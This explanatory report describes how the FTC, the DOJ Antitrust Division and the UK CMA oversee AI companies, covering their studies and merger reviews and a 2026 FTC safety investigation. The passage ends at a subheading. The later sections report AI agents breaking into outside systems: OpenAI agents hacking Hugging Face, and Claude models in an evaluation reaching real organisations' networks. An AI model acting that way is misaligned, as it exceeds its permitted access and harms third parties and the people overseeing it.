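# Working at competition and antitrust agencies as a route into AI policy

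## The three agencies and their legal powers

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops companies from gaining or keeping market power by means other than a better or cheaper product. In the United States, the federal enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). In the United Kingdom, the main enforcer is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The FTC and the CMA also enforce consumer protection law, which deals with companies that cheat or mislead their customers.

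The three agencies matter to AI policy, though none is an AI regulator, because of how AI companies buy and sell. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), depend on a few chip makers and on cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The labs sign very large deals with these suppliers and sell to the public. The agencies can force any of these companies to hand over internal documents, which few other public bodies can do. That access is a large part of why someone interested in AI policy might want to work at one of the agencies.

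### What competition law forbids

Both countries forbid agreements that restrain competition, the abuse of monopoly power, and mergers that would substantially lessen competition.

Price fixing, in which rivals agree on a price, is the clearest example of an unlawful agreement. Software can help rivals do this. The DOJ sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, and the two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no money, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), but accepted limits on using nonpublic data to recommend rents and to train its algorithm.

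American courts judge agreements between rivals by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers or territories are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Defendants cannot argue that the price was fair or that nobody suffered. In a court filing described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the DOJ called the rule "a substantive rule of law, not a mere evidentiary shortcut." Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

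Two frontier labs that agreed on a subscription price would face the per se rule, while a joint project to test each other's models would probably fall under the rule of reason. The court would then judge the project by its effect on competition, not by how much safer it made the models. Sharing information can be enough to bring a lawsuit. The DOJ sued Agri Stats, which collected nonpublic information from competing meat processors, and DLA Piper reports a proposed settlement in May 2026. Companies have had little official guidance on which collaborations are legal since the two US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's first-quarter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

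Both countries allow monopolies but forbid companies from getting or keeping one by shutting rivals out. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had done this in search, largely by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. The remedies ruling a year later barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI assistant as well as for search. The judge rejected many of the government's other proposals, as Sidley's *September Antitrust and Competition Bulletin* (2025) recounts.

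The clearest AI example of merger enforcement is the FTC's December 2021 lawsuit to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals license. The FTC worried that the deal would give Nvidia control over technology its competitors needed. The companies abandoned the deal two months later.

### The Federal Trade Commission

*Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) explains how the FTC came to have its odd combination of duties. Congress passed the first antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890. By the early 1910s it was unhappy with how narrowly judges read the Act and with how the DOJ enforced it, so in 1914 it passed the Clayton Act and the FTC Act. Section 5 of the FTC Act banned "unfair methods of competition". In 1931, in a case about a dangerous health cure, the Supreme Court ruled that this phrase required an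 injury to competition, so a company could deceive its customers without breaking section 5 as long as no rival suffered. Congress closed that gap in 1938 by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

Section 5 now covers both competition and consumer protection. On competition, it forbids what the Sherman Act forbids and, in the FTC's long-held view, somewhat more. The FTC has seldom used that extra authority, but Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador wants to use it ambitiously. On consumer protection, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A lab that advertised safety tests it had never run would be acting deceptively. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid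 and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The FTC has two main ways of compelling information. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to answer written questions and supply documents for a study, even if the FTC doesn't suspect it of breaking the law. The agency used these orders to study partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. A civil investigative demand is a civil subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony, used in law enforcement investigations. The recipient can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

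Leadership decides who receives these demands, and the recipients vary widely. In January 2026 the FTC sent them to medical organisations over their published statements on treating gender dysphoria in minors. In March it refused three petitions to quash them.

Ferguson's speech also compares the agency's two kinds of case. Monopoly cases are slow. A court ruled on the FTC's suit against Meta five years after the filing, and the suit against Amazon, filed in 2023, was heading for a trial in 2027. Expert witnesses alone can cost tens of millions of dollars. The government generally cannot recover money for the victims of antitrust violations, and judges hesitate to break companies up. Consumer cases take less time and can return money to consumers. Ferguson's main example is Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement over Prime subscriptions, which included $1.5 billion for more than 35 million customers.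 The chairman was defending a record, but the difference in speed matters for AI because a monopoly suit against a frontier lab could easily outlast several generations of its models.

A first violation of section 5 carries no fine by itself. The Amazon penalty was based on a narrower statute about online subscriptions. A company that has only committed an unfair or deceptive practice usually settles through a consent order, which typically binds it for 20 years and exposes it to fines if it violates the order. Consent orders can also impose other requirements. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

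### The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice

The Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, and has no consumer protection side. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, and section 2 covers monopolization. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". The Division issues its own civil investigative demands in civil investigations. To change what a company does, it has to sue in federal court or settle.

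Only the DOJ can bring federal criminal antitrust cases. It prosecutes agreements that fall under the per se rule and uses grand jury subpoenas to gather evidence. These cases are often small and unrelated to technology. DLA Piper (2025) describes one in which a Florida seafood buyer named Dopico admitted to fixing purchase prices with others by text and phone, in a trade worth about $8 million. He faced a maximum of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum fine for a company is usually $100 million. The same statute applies to executives of frontier labs, which helps explain why their lawyers are nervous about any agreement with a rival.

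The Division shares merger control with the FTC. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify both agencies of large deals and then wait while one of them reviews the deal. That agency can demand many more internal documents before the wait ends. Neither agency can forbid a merger on its own. It can ask a court to block the deal or accept a remedy, most often a divestiture, in which the company sells part of the business. Under Trump, both agencies have been willing to accept divestitures but have usually called promises about future behaviour ineffective, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) for the second quarter.

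### The Competition and Markets Authority

The CMA has a narrower reach than its American counterparts, but it depends less on judges because it can usually decide a case itself. A company that disputes the decision then has to appeal.

It can open a market study, an inquiry into how a whole market works that accuses nobody of breaking the law. It can require companies to supply documents and data for the study. A study may end in recommendations, or it may lead to a longer market investigation, after which the CMA can impose binding changes, up to the sale of a business, even if every company in the market has obeyed the law. American agencies have nothing like this. (The CMA's 2023 review of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, was a less formal exercise.)

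The UK's CMA can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which can require much less than a majority stake. Partnerships between cloud providers and frontier labs can therefore fall within its jurisdiction. Companies generally don't have to notify the CMA of a deal, but it can call one in for review and can block or unwind it. For a global company, that can end the deal everywhere. The law firm HeplerBroom warned clients in *Antitrust 2026 Federal Mixed Signals State Ascendancy and Global Complexity* (2026) that clearance from US federal agencies gives little assurance that a deal won't be challenged elsewhere.

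The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA designate a very large firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the firm has substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA can then set rules of conduct for that firm and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The Act's information powers are unusually technical: the CMA can require a firm to run a specified test or demonstration of its systems. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation covered the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results but not the Gemini assistant.

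Until April 2025 the CMA had to go to court to enforce consumer law. The Act also lets it decide for itself that a company has broken that law, order the company to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of turnover.

| Power | Who must give what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 6(b) order (FTC) | Companies: written answers and documents | A published study, no penalty |
| Civil investigative demand (FTC, DOJ) | Anyone with relevant evidence: documents, answers, testimony | A lawsuit or settlement; changes to conduct, sometimes refunds or a break-up |
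| Grand jury subpoena (DOJ) | Companies and individuals: documents, testimony | Prison and criminal fines |
| Merger review (FTC, DOJ) | The merging companies: notice of the deal, internal documents | A court order against the deal, or a divestiture |
| Merger review (CMA) | The merging companies and others in the market: documents and data | A ban, a divestiture or binding promises |
| Market study (CMA) | Companies in the market: documents and data | Recommendations, or a longer investigation and binding orders |
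| Strategic market status (CMA) | Mainly the large digital firm: information, including test results | Conduct rules; fines up to 10% of turnover |
| Consumer enforcement (CMA) | Traders: documents and information | Compensation; fines up to 10% of turnover |

Strict confidentiality rules in both countries bar staff from passing this material on, and in the UK unlawful disclosure is a crime. An official may learn a good deal about how a frontier lab operates but be unable to tell anyone outside the agency.

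### What the statutes were not for

Congress and Parliament did not write these statutes to prevent catastrophic accidents or the misuse of AI. A lab could lose control of a model, or sell one that helps a customer make a biological weapon, without fixing prices, abusing a monopoly or buying a rival. None of the three agencies can require a lab to get a licence before it trains or releases a model.

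Of the agencies' legal powers, consumer law comes closest to addressing AI safety. False claims about safeguards are deceptive, and the unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC could act before anyone gets hurt. But the test concerns injury to consumers, and the victims of a serious misuse might never have used the product. Applying the test this way would also require leaders willing to interpret it broadly, and the current leadership has moved toward a narrower interpretation.

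### How the US agencies divided AI in 2024

The FTC and the DOJ can both bring civil antitrust cases, so they agree on who will handle what. In early June 2024 they divided responsibility for AI, with the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI and the DOJ taking Nvidia. Mintz's *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight* summarises the deal as major software companies for the FTC and a large chip manufacturer for the DOJ.

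The heads of both agencies had broad ambitions then. FTC chair Lina Khan said the agency was looking at everything from chips to applications. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, wanted to act "with urgency" and was particularly interested in deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff without buying the company, since companies don't have to notify the agencies of most such deals. Both officials had left by the end of January 2025, so the agreement is a useful record of who investigated whom but a poor guide to either agency's current priorities.

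### Leaders and AI priorities in late 2026

Andrew Ferguson has chaired the FTC since January 2025. At a conference in August 2026, he called competition between developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their near-weekly releases (*Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). His concern was chips, power and construction, where an existing monopolist might squeeze AI developers or a company might gain control of a bottleneck through acquisitions. In consumer protection, his priority was marketing that overstates what a product does. He said the FTC no longer pursued AI tools merely because somebody might use them illegally, as it had under Biden. The FTC looked much less relaxed about frontier labs a month later, when Bolt (2026) reported its investigation in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top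 AI Firms*.

The FTC's priorities are also closer to the president's than they once were. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a Supreme Court decision has since left the agency as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, seems to accept this. In September he said he was personally suspicious of AI companies that want exemptions from antitrust law, but noted that Trump would set federal AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

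The Antitrust Division has had trouble keeping a head. The Senate confirmed Gail Slater by 78 votes to 19 in March 2025, but Slater left in early 2026. FGS Global's *A breakdown of the latest news, moves and trends* reports that Slater resigned, while a later note by the same consultancy reports that Slater was removed after resisting a settlement the administration wanted. Omeed Assefi then served as acting head until June, when the attorney general gave the job's powers to Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, according to a report that Rajan relayed for Reuters. Trump formally nominated Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, on July 21 (Larkin, 2026). The post was still vacant when Candeub appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

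Candeub told the senators that the priorities would be housing, healthcare and higher education. FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open* does not list AI among them, although Candeub stood by an older argument that the largest technology platforms threaten democratic debate. The same note raises doubts about how much freedom any confirmed head would have. Woodward's interests seem to lie elsewhere. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reports that in October Woodward gave a talk to some of the Division's lawyers and encouraged them to take temporary posts in a new fraud division.

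Sarah Cardell became chief executive of the CMA in 2022. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, and that May they told the agency to put economic growth at the centre of its work. In April 2024 the CMA said it was worried that companies might restrict access to the inputs for foundation models, that incumbents might use their hold on existing markets to steer customers' choices, and that partnerships might entrench the strongest players. Its more recent moves have been narrower, such as a January 2026 proposal that Google should let publishers keep their content out of its AI search summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results.

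## What the agencies' studies and deal reviews found

The CMA's worries about AI in April 2024 came out of a review it opened on 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA's plan for the review, set out three themes: how companies compete to develop foundation models, how the models might affect competition in other markets such as search and office software, and whether products that use them mislead consumers.

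On page 7, the CMA also listed topics it would leave to others. These included copyright, privacy, jobs, most questions about chip supply, artificial general intelligence and "wider issues of AI alignment" (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Anyone who had joined the team hoping to work on catastrophic risk would have found it out of scope.

The CMA relied on voluntary cooperation for its evidence. It planned to read existing research, hold meetings and send "short information requests", and it invited anyone with an interest to write in by 2 June. It could compel documents for this sort of work only once it had published a formal market study notice, which it never did. Companies could therefore choose what to tell it, and they had a reason to be careful because the CMA warned that it might use their answers in enforcement.

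The CMA had heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others by the time it reported on 18 September 2023, according to its *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. Its main fear was that the market would gradually become concentrated. Building a leading model takes a lot of data, computing power and skilled staff, which the largest technology companies already have, along with the money to buy more. If each generation of models needs more of these than the last, smaller developers drop out. The remaining companies can then put their models into products that people already use, collect more data from those users and improve the models further. Eventually a few companies can charge high prices for mediocre products.

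The CMA did not claim that this was happening. It treated the outcome as dependent on several unknowns, including whether developers would keep needing larger models, whether customers would need cutting-edge performance, and whether open-source developers could find reliable funding. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright summarised these unknowns for clients. Another law firm, Cooley, noted in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) that the report identified no current competition problem.

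The CMA proposed seven principles, none of them legally binding, and Cooley matched them to the levels of the market. For developing models, the CMA wanted open access to inputs and a diversity of business models, both open and closed. For the markets where businesses use the models, it wanted choice, the flexibility to switch between models or use several, and fair dealing, which rules out tactics such as anti-competitive bundling. For consumers, it wanted transparency about what the models get wrong. It wanted accountability for outputs at every level.

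### The April 2024 update

Seven months later, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told an audience in Washington that the agency had been "curious" when it started this work but now had "real concerns" (CMA press release, 11 April 2024). She described three risks, over inputs, customers' choices and partnerships, which all rest on the same reasoning. A company that sells computing power and also owns a search engine can hold back a rival AI developer, and it has a motive to do so because that developer's product might replace the search engine.

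The best-known number in the update is the count of more than 90 partnerships since 2019 between AI companies and six large firms (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) explains that staff used public sources and counted cash investments and any relationship that either company called a partnership or collaboration. A multibillion-dollar stake in a frontier lab and an agreement to list a start-up's model in a cloud catalogue could therefore each count as one partnership. Most of the deals did not seem to involve a stake of 50% or more. The count shows how widely the six firms had formed partnerships, but very little about how much control they had.

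More useful to a merger lawyer is the list of features that would worry the CMA in a particular partnership:

- one partner already has power over an input that developers need;
- the models are highly capable or could become so;
- one partner has power in a market where the models will be used;
- one partner gains influence over the other's development or deployment of models, especially if they exchange information and their incentives line up.

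The CMA also cut the principles from seven to six. It dropped flexibility as a separate principle and moved the ability to switch into choice, which now covered consumers as well as businesses. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reproduces the new list. Under accountability, the CMA specified that developers must give the companies deploying their models enough information to assess the risks.

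The update discussed safety more often than the 2023 plan would suggest. The CMA urged companies to look for weaknesses in their models through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One developer told staff that bad actors can strip the safeguards from an open-source model more easily, while another participant argued that openness lets outsiders find faults. The CMA thought both kinds of model carried risks but wanted open ones to survive. It also warned that burdensome AI rules could leave only large firms able to comply, and it backed a House of Lords committee's call to make market competition an explicit aim of UK AI policy. CMA staff therefore have a say in debates about safety regulation, but the agency's brief inclines them to ask how a rule would burden small developers.

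The CMA promised a paper on AI chips and another update in autumn 2024. The last entry in the timetable on the review's web page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), is dated 16 April 2024. The CMA now describes its AI work as monitoring, with attention to investment and growth as well as competition, and says it may publish updates "from time to time".

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC studied a narrower subject and used compulsory powers. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, about the three largest partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The companies supplied information until September. The agency's Office of Technology published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

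| Partnership | Investment in the lab | Cloud spending the lab committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment after Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures look small by late 2026, and they came from news reports and company announcements. Staff had the contracts, but because of the confidentiality rules, the report's new material is mostly about how the deals worked.

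Each cloud provider had equity in its partner and a share of its revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Internal documents showed that some of the companies had thought an outright takeover was possible.

Cloud providers' rights to influence their partner labs varied. At least one provider could advise the lab's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so in practice it could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. This may be the most interesting term in the report for AI policy because it gives a supplier some control over the release of a frontier model.

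The partners committed to buying computing from the cloud providers that invested in them, so much of the investment went back to the investors. Staff called this "circular spending". A cloud provider that invests this way risks less than the headline amount. One provider reasoned internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

The partners also exchanged a great deal of information. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. One cloud provider looked at weekly revenue trends. One document shows a provider planning to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud providers were building models that might compete with those of the labs they had funded.

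Based on these terms, the FTC staff identified three areas to watch. The partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power and talent, make it expensive for a lab to change cloud providers, and give the cloud providers sensitive information that their rivals lack.

The evidence for these is uneven. Staff had internal documents about shortages of computing power. On switching, they noted that OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving 17 months later. Their source is a three-word note, "move to azure", attached to a change in OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, a 2019 model. It took someone technical to think of looking there, but one edit to an old repository is weak evidence of how long the company's main systems took to move.

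### What a 6(b) order can find out

The report's appendix contains the order's five questions, which are the best available sample of the work staff do on such a study. Staff have to guess which documents a company has and describe them precisely enough that its lawyers can't avoid producing them.

In answer to the first question, respondents had to provide every agreement behind the partnership, including side letters, and each strategic reason for the deal that any officer, director or employee had discussed. Companies can leave some of those reasons out of their press releases. One cloud provider had publicly said its investment decision was separate from the lab's cloud contract. The internal documents suggested that several respondents saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment.

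The order's second question was about influence. It covered the subject, dates and participants of regular meetings between the partners, and their dealings over product launches, prices, access and staffing. Outsiders could already find out who sat on OpenAI's board, but a cloud provider with no board seat might still discuss a lab's plans with it every week. The answers could reveal such discussions, which shareholder records could not show.

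In its fourth question, the FTC asked for senior management's documents since January 2022 on, among other things, the company's willingness to supply computing power to others. Outsiders can't tell from a waiting list whether a cloud provider has run out of chips or is favouring its partner. One provider had written that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", who were getting steep discounts. GPUs are the chips most developers use to train models. In 2023 a provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. That suggests the shortage was real, though it doesn't establish which customers should have gone without chips.

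The last question required the companies to hand over whatever they had given any other government on the same subjects. None of the five questions was about safety testing.

The published report is less specific than this. Staff removed names and blacked out passages, and often could say only that something applied to "at least one partnership" of the three.

### Ferguson's dissent

The FTC released the report on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Ferguson, then still a commissioner, voted to publish it but objected to its fifth section, on the areas to watch. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) argues that the Commission should not have published "speculation about what the future may hold" because the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. Ferguson wrote that readers should skip the section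 or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the statement.

The staff had already conceded much of this. They wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, that they had evidence from only five companies, and that judging the effect on competition was "beyond the scope". To judge that effect, they would have needed evidence from rival cloud providers, other AI developers and customers.

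Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm to competition. But the whole section should not be dismissed, because it includes the documents about chip shortages, which are evidence of the companies' conduct at the time. An earlier, longer FTC study examined acquisitions that five technology companies had not had to report, and counted 616 transactions over roughly a decade. That study took about 19 months, and a study of AI contracts that took as long might well have described deals that the companies had since rewritten.

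In his dissent, Ferguson also praised the description of the contracts and the account of how the AI industry fits together, and said that Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. Staff who want to publish under similar leadership would do well to stick closely to their documents.

### The CMA's merger inquiries

While the FTC was collecting documents, the CMA was asking whether some of the same partnerships counted as mergers. Under UK law, it has to answer that before it can consider any harm. To count, a deal must give one company at least material influence over the other and be large enough in the UK. At the time, large enough generally meant that the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service and the deal had increased their share.

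| Deal | Opened | Decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025 | Not a reviewable merger: Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | July 2024 | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | August 2024 | September 2024 | Not reviewable: too small in the UK |
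| Alphabet and Anthropic | October 2024 | November 2024 | Not reviewable: no material influence |

The CMA spent about 15 months on the OpenAI case without assessing whether the partnership harmed competition. It believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since taken control of the lab's commercial policy. It concluded that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

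Inflection was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how were enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Pi had few UK users and was a weak competitor. The CMA's reasoning matters more than the clearance because Kanter had been interested in this kind of deal at the DOJ.

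The CMA closed the two Anthropic cases for different reasons. Amazon's investment did not meet the size tests, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon (then a $4 billion investor, later an $8 billion one) had material influence over Anthropic. Even one of the world's most important AI labs can have too little UK business for British merger law to reach its investors. In the Google case, the CMA did assess influence and found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

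### What the studies changed

None of the four inquiries led to a ban or a condition, and no lawsuit seems to have followed the FTC's report on the three partnerships it studied. The clearest change in a company's behaviour came in July 2024, while the agencies were still at work, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Reuters linked the move to antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft probably lost little by it. A spokesperson said the company would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and the FTC staff's findings suggest that a cloud provider can learn more from contracts and embedded engineers than from observing board meetings.

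The CMA's work contributed to other proceedings. Its 2024 update pointed to a separate investigation of the cloud market, which was to consider the effect of foundation models. That investigation ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA prioritize considering Microsoft and Amazon for strategic market status. Designation would subject two of the frontier labs' main suppliers of computing power to the CMA's conduct rules. This kind of influence is slow and depends on whether later leaders want to use it.

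The FTC has also used its study powers on a subject closer to safety. In September 2025, under Ferguson, it sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from engagement, how they approve the chatbots' characters and how they enforce age limits. The 2024 orders had hardly touched on these subjects of how AI products behave and what companies knew of the dangers. The partnership study took a year from orders to report. Almost 15 months after the chatbot orders went out, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

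## What investigations and the dispute over safety agreements show

The FTC's investigation of frontier labs has moved much faster than its chatbot study. Less than four weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency had demanded documents from two labs and testimony from executives. The investigation is also a law enforcement matter, so it could end in a lawsuit, not just a report.

### The FTC's investigation of frontier labs

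The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. One official told the New York Post that Ferguson had begun it "a few weeks ago" but also that it came before the Hugging Face incident, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. Those dates don't quite fit together, because OpenAI disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The official quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* said more clearly that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made them more urgent.

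The news broke a day after executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, where Trump backed self-regulation. The accord and the investigation can be reconciled because the FTC can enforce voluntary promises when they are made publicly. A company that breaks a public promise about safety may have deceived its customers.

The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). METR makes more sense as a witness than as a target, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it to investigate their security incidents independently, and it probably holds records that the FTC wants. Unfortunately, labs may show evaluators less if they expect the FTC to read the evaluators' files.

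On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subject was potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

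The list of documents gives a fair idea of what the staff do. Incident records show what went wrong, internal papers on safeguards show what the company knew, and marketing shows what it told customers. Staff can then look for inconsistencies among the three.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi for *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. The agency also plans to send demands to more organisations. No later step seems to have become public by early December.

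Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in the autumn. The week before the document demands went out, the group responded to what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this instruction, whereas the FTC can go to court. Ferguson's two posts could bring the FTC's staff more resources and attention, but they also make the case more likely to end early if the White House reaches an understanding with the labs.

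### What consumer protection law can reach

Deception is the easier theory for the FTC to use. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that labs' voluntary safety statements could become evidence against them, and describes a case that helps test this idea. In evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were actually online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July.

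The false statement in that case was made to a model, not a customer, so it was not a deceptive practice. If a lab had told customers that it ran its dangerous tests in sealed environments, the FTC would have a better case, provided the claim mattered to their decision to buy.

A practice can be unfair without a false claim, but it must cause substantial injury to consumers or be likely to. The FTC has used section 5 against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A lab that carelessly lets an agent break into a site full of personal data has done something fairly similar. Ferguson seems to be thinking along these lines. He has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if those tests lead to hacks. The investigation concerns what the labs themselves did, so it is also consistent with his August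 statement that the FTC no longer pursues AI tools merely because somebody might misuse them.

Injury would be hard to prove. If an agent entered a company's network, read a few files and left, FTC staff would have to show that this was likely to harm consumers. Several of the incidents also involved unreleased models, and no customer had relied on any claim about them. Ferguson has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, but the FTC has no general power to inspect a model before release.

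A settlement could still change how a lab works. The FTC's data security orders often require regular outside audits, and a similar order could make a lab isolate its test machines and report incidents for 20 years. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

Anthropic also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC official who spoke on September 30 called the inquiry industry-wide. So far the public evidence partly supports both claims. OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length on the same day, which suggests the agency is not pursuing Anthropic alone. But Anthropic is the only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed it wants to question, and the FTC confirmed this on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Curi thought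 the government's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning.

That goes slightly beyond the evidence. Companies selling shares have a strong legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, and the unnamed people at other companies may be just as senior. Both labs had also reported serious incidents, which is reason enough to start with them. If Google and xAI, which build competing models, never receive comparable demands, Anthropic's complaint will look stronger. Career staff would have little say in who receives them, since the leadership decides whom to investigate.

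### Why a joint slowdown raises an antitrust problem

While the FTC was examining whether labs had been careless, some labs were seeking permission to coordinate on safety. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) dates to September 12. He wrote that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

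The labs want to act together because a lab that stops alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor. Anthropic's essay said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

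An agreement would provide that confidence, but section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between rivals. The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do.

#### Sharing the results of safety tests

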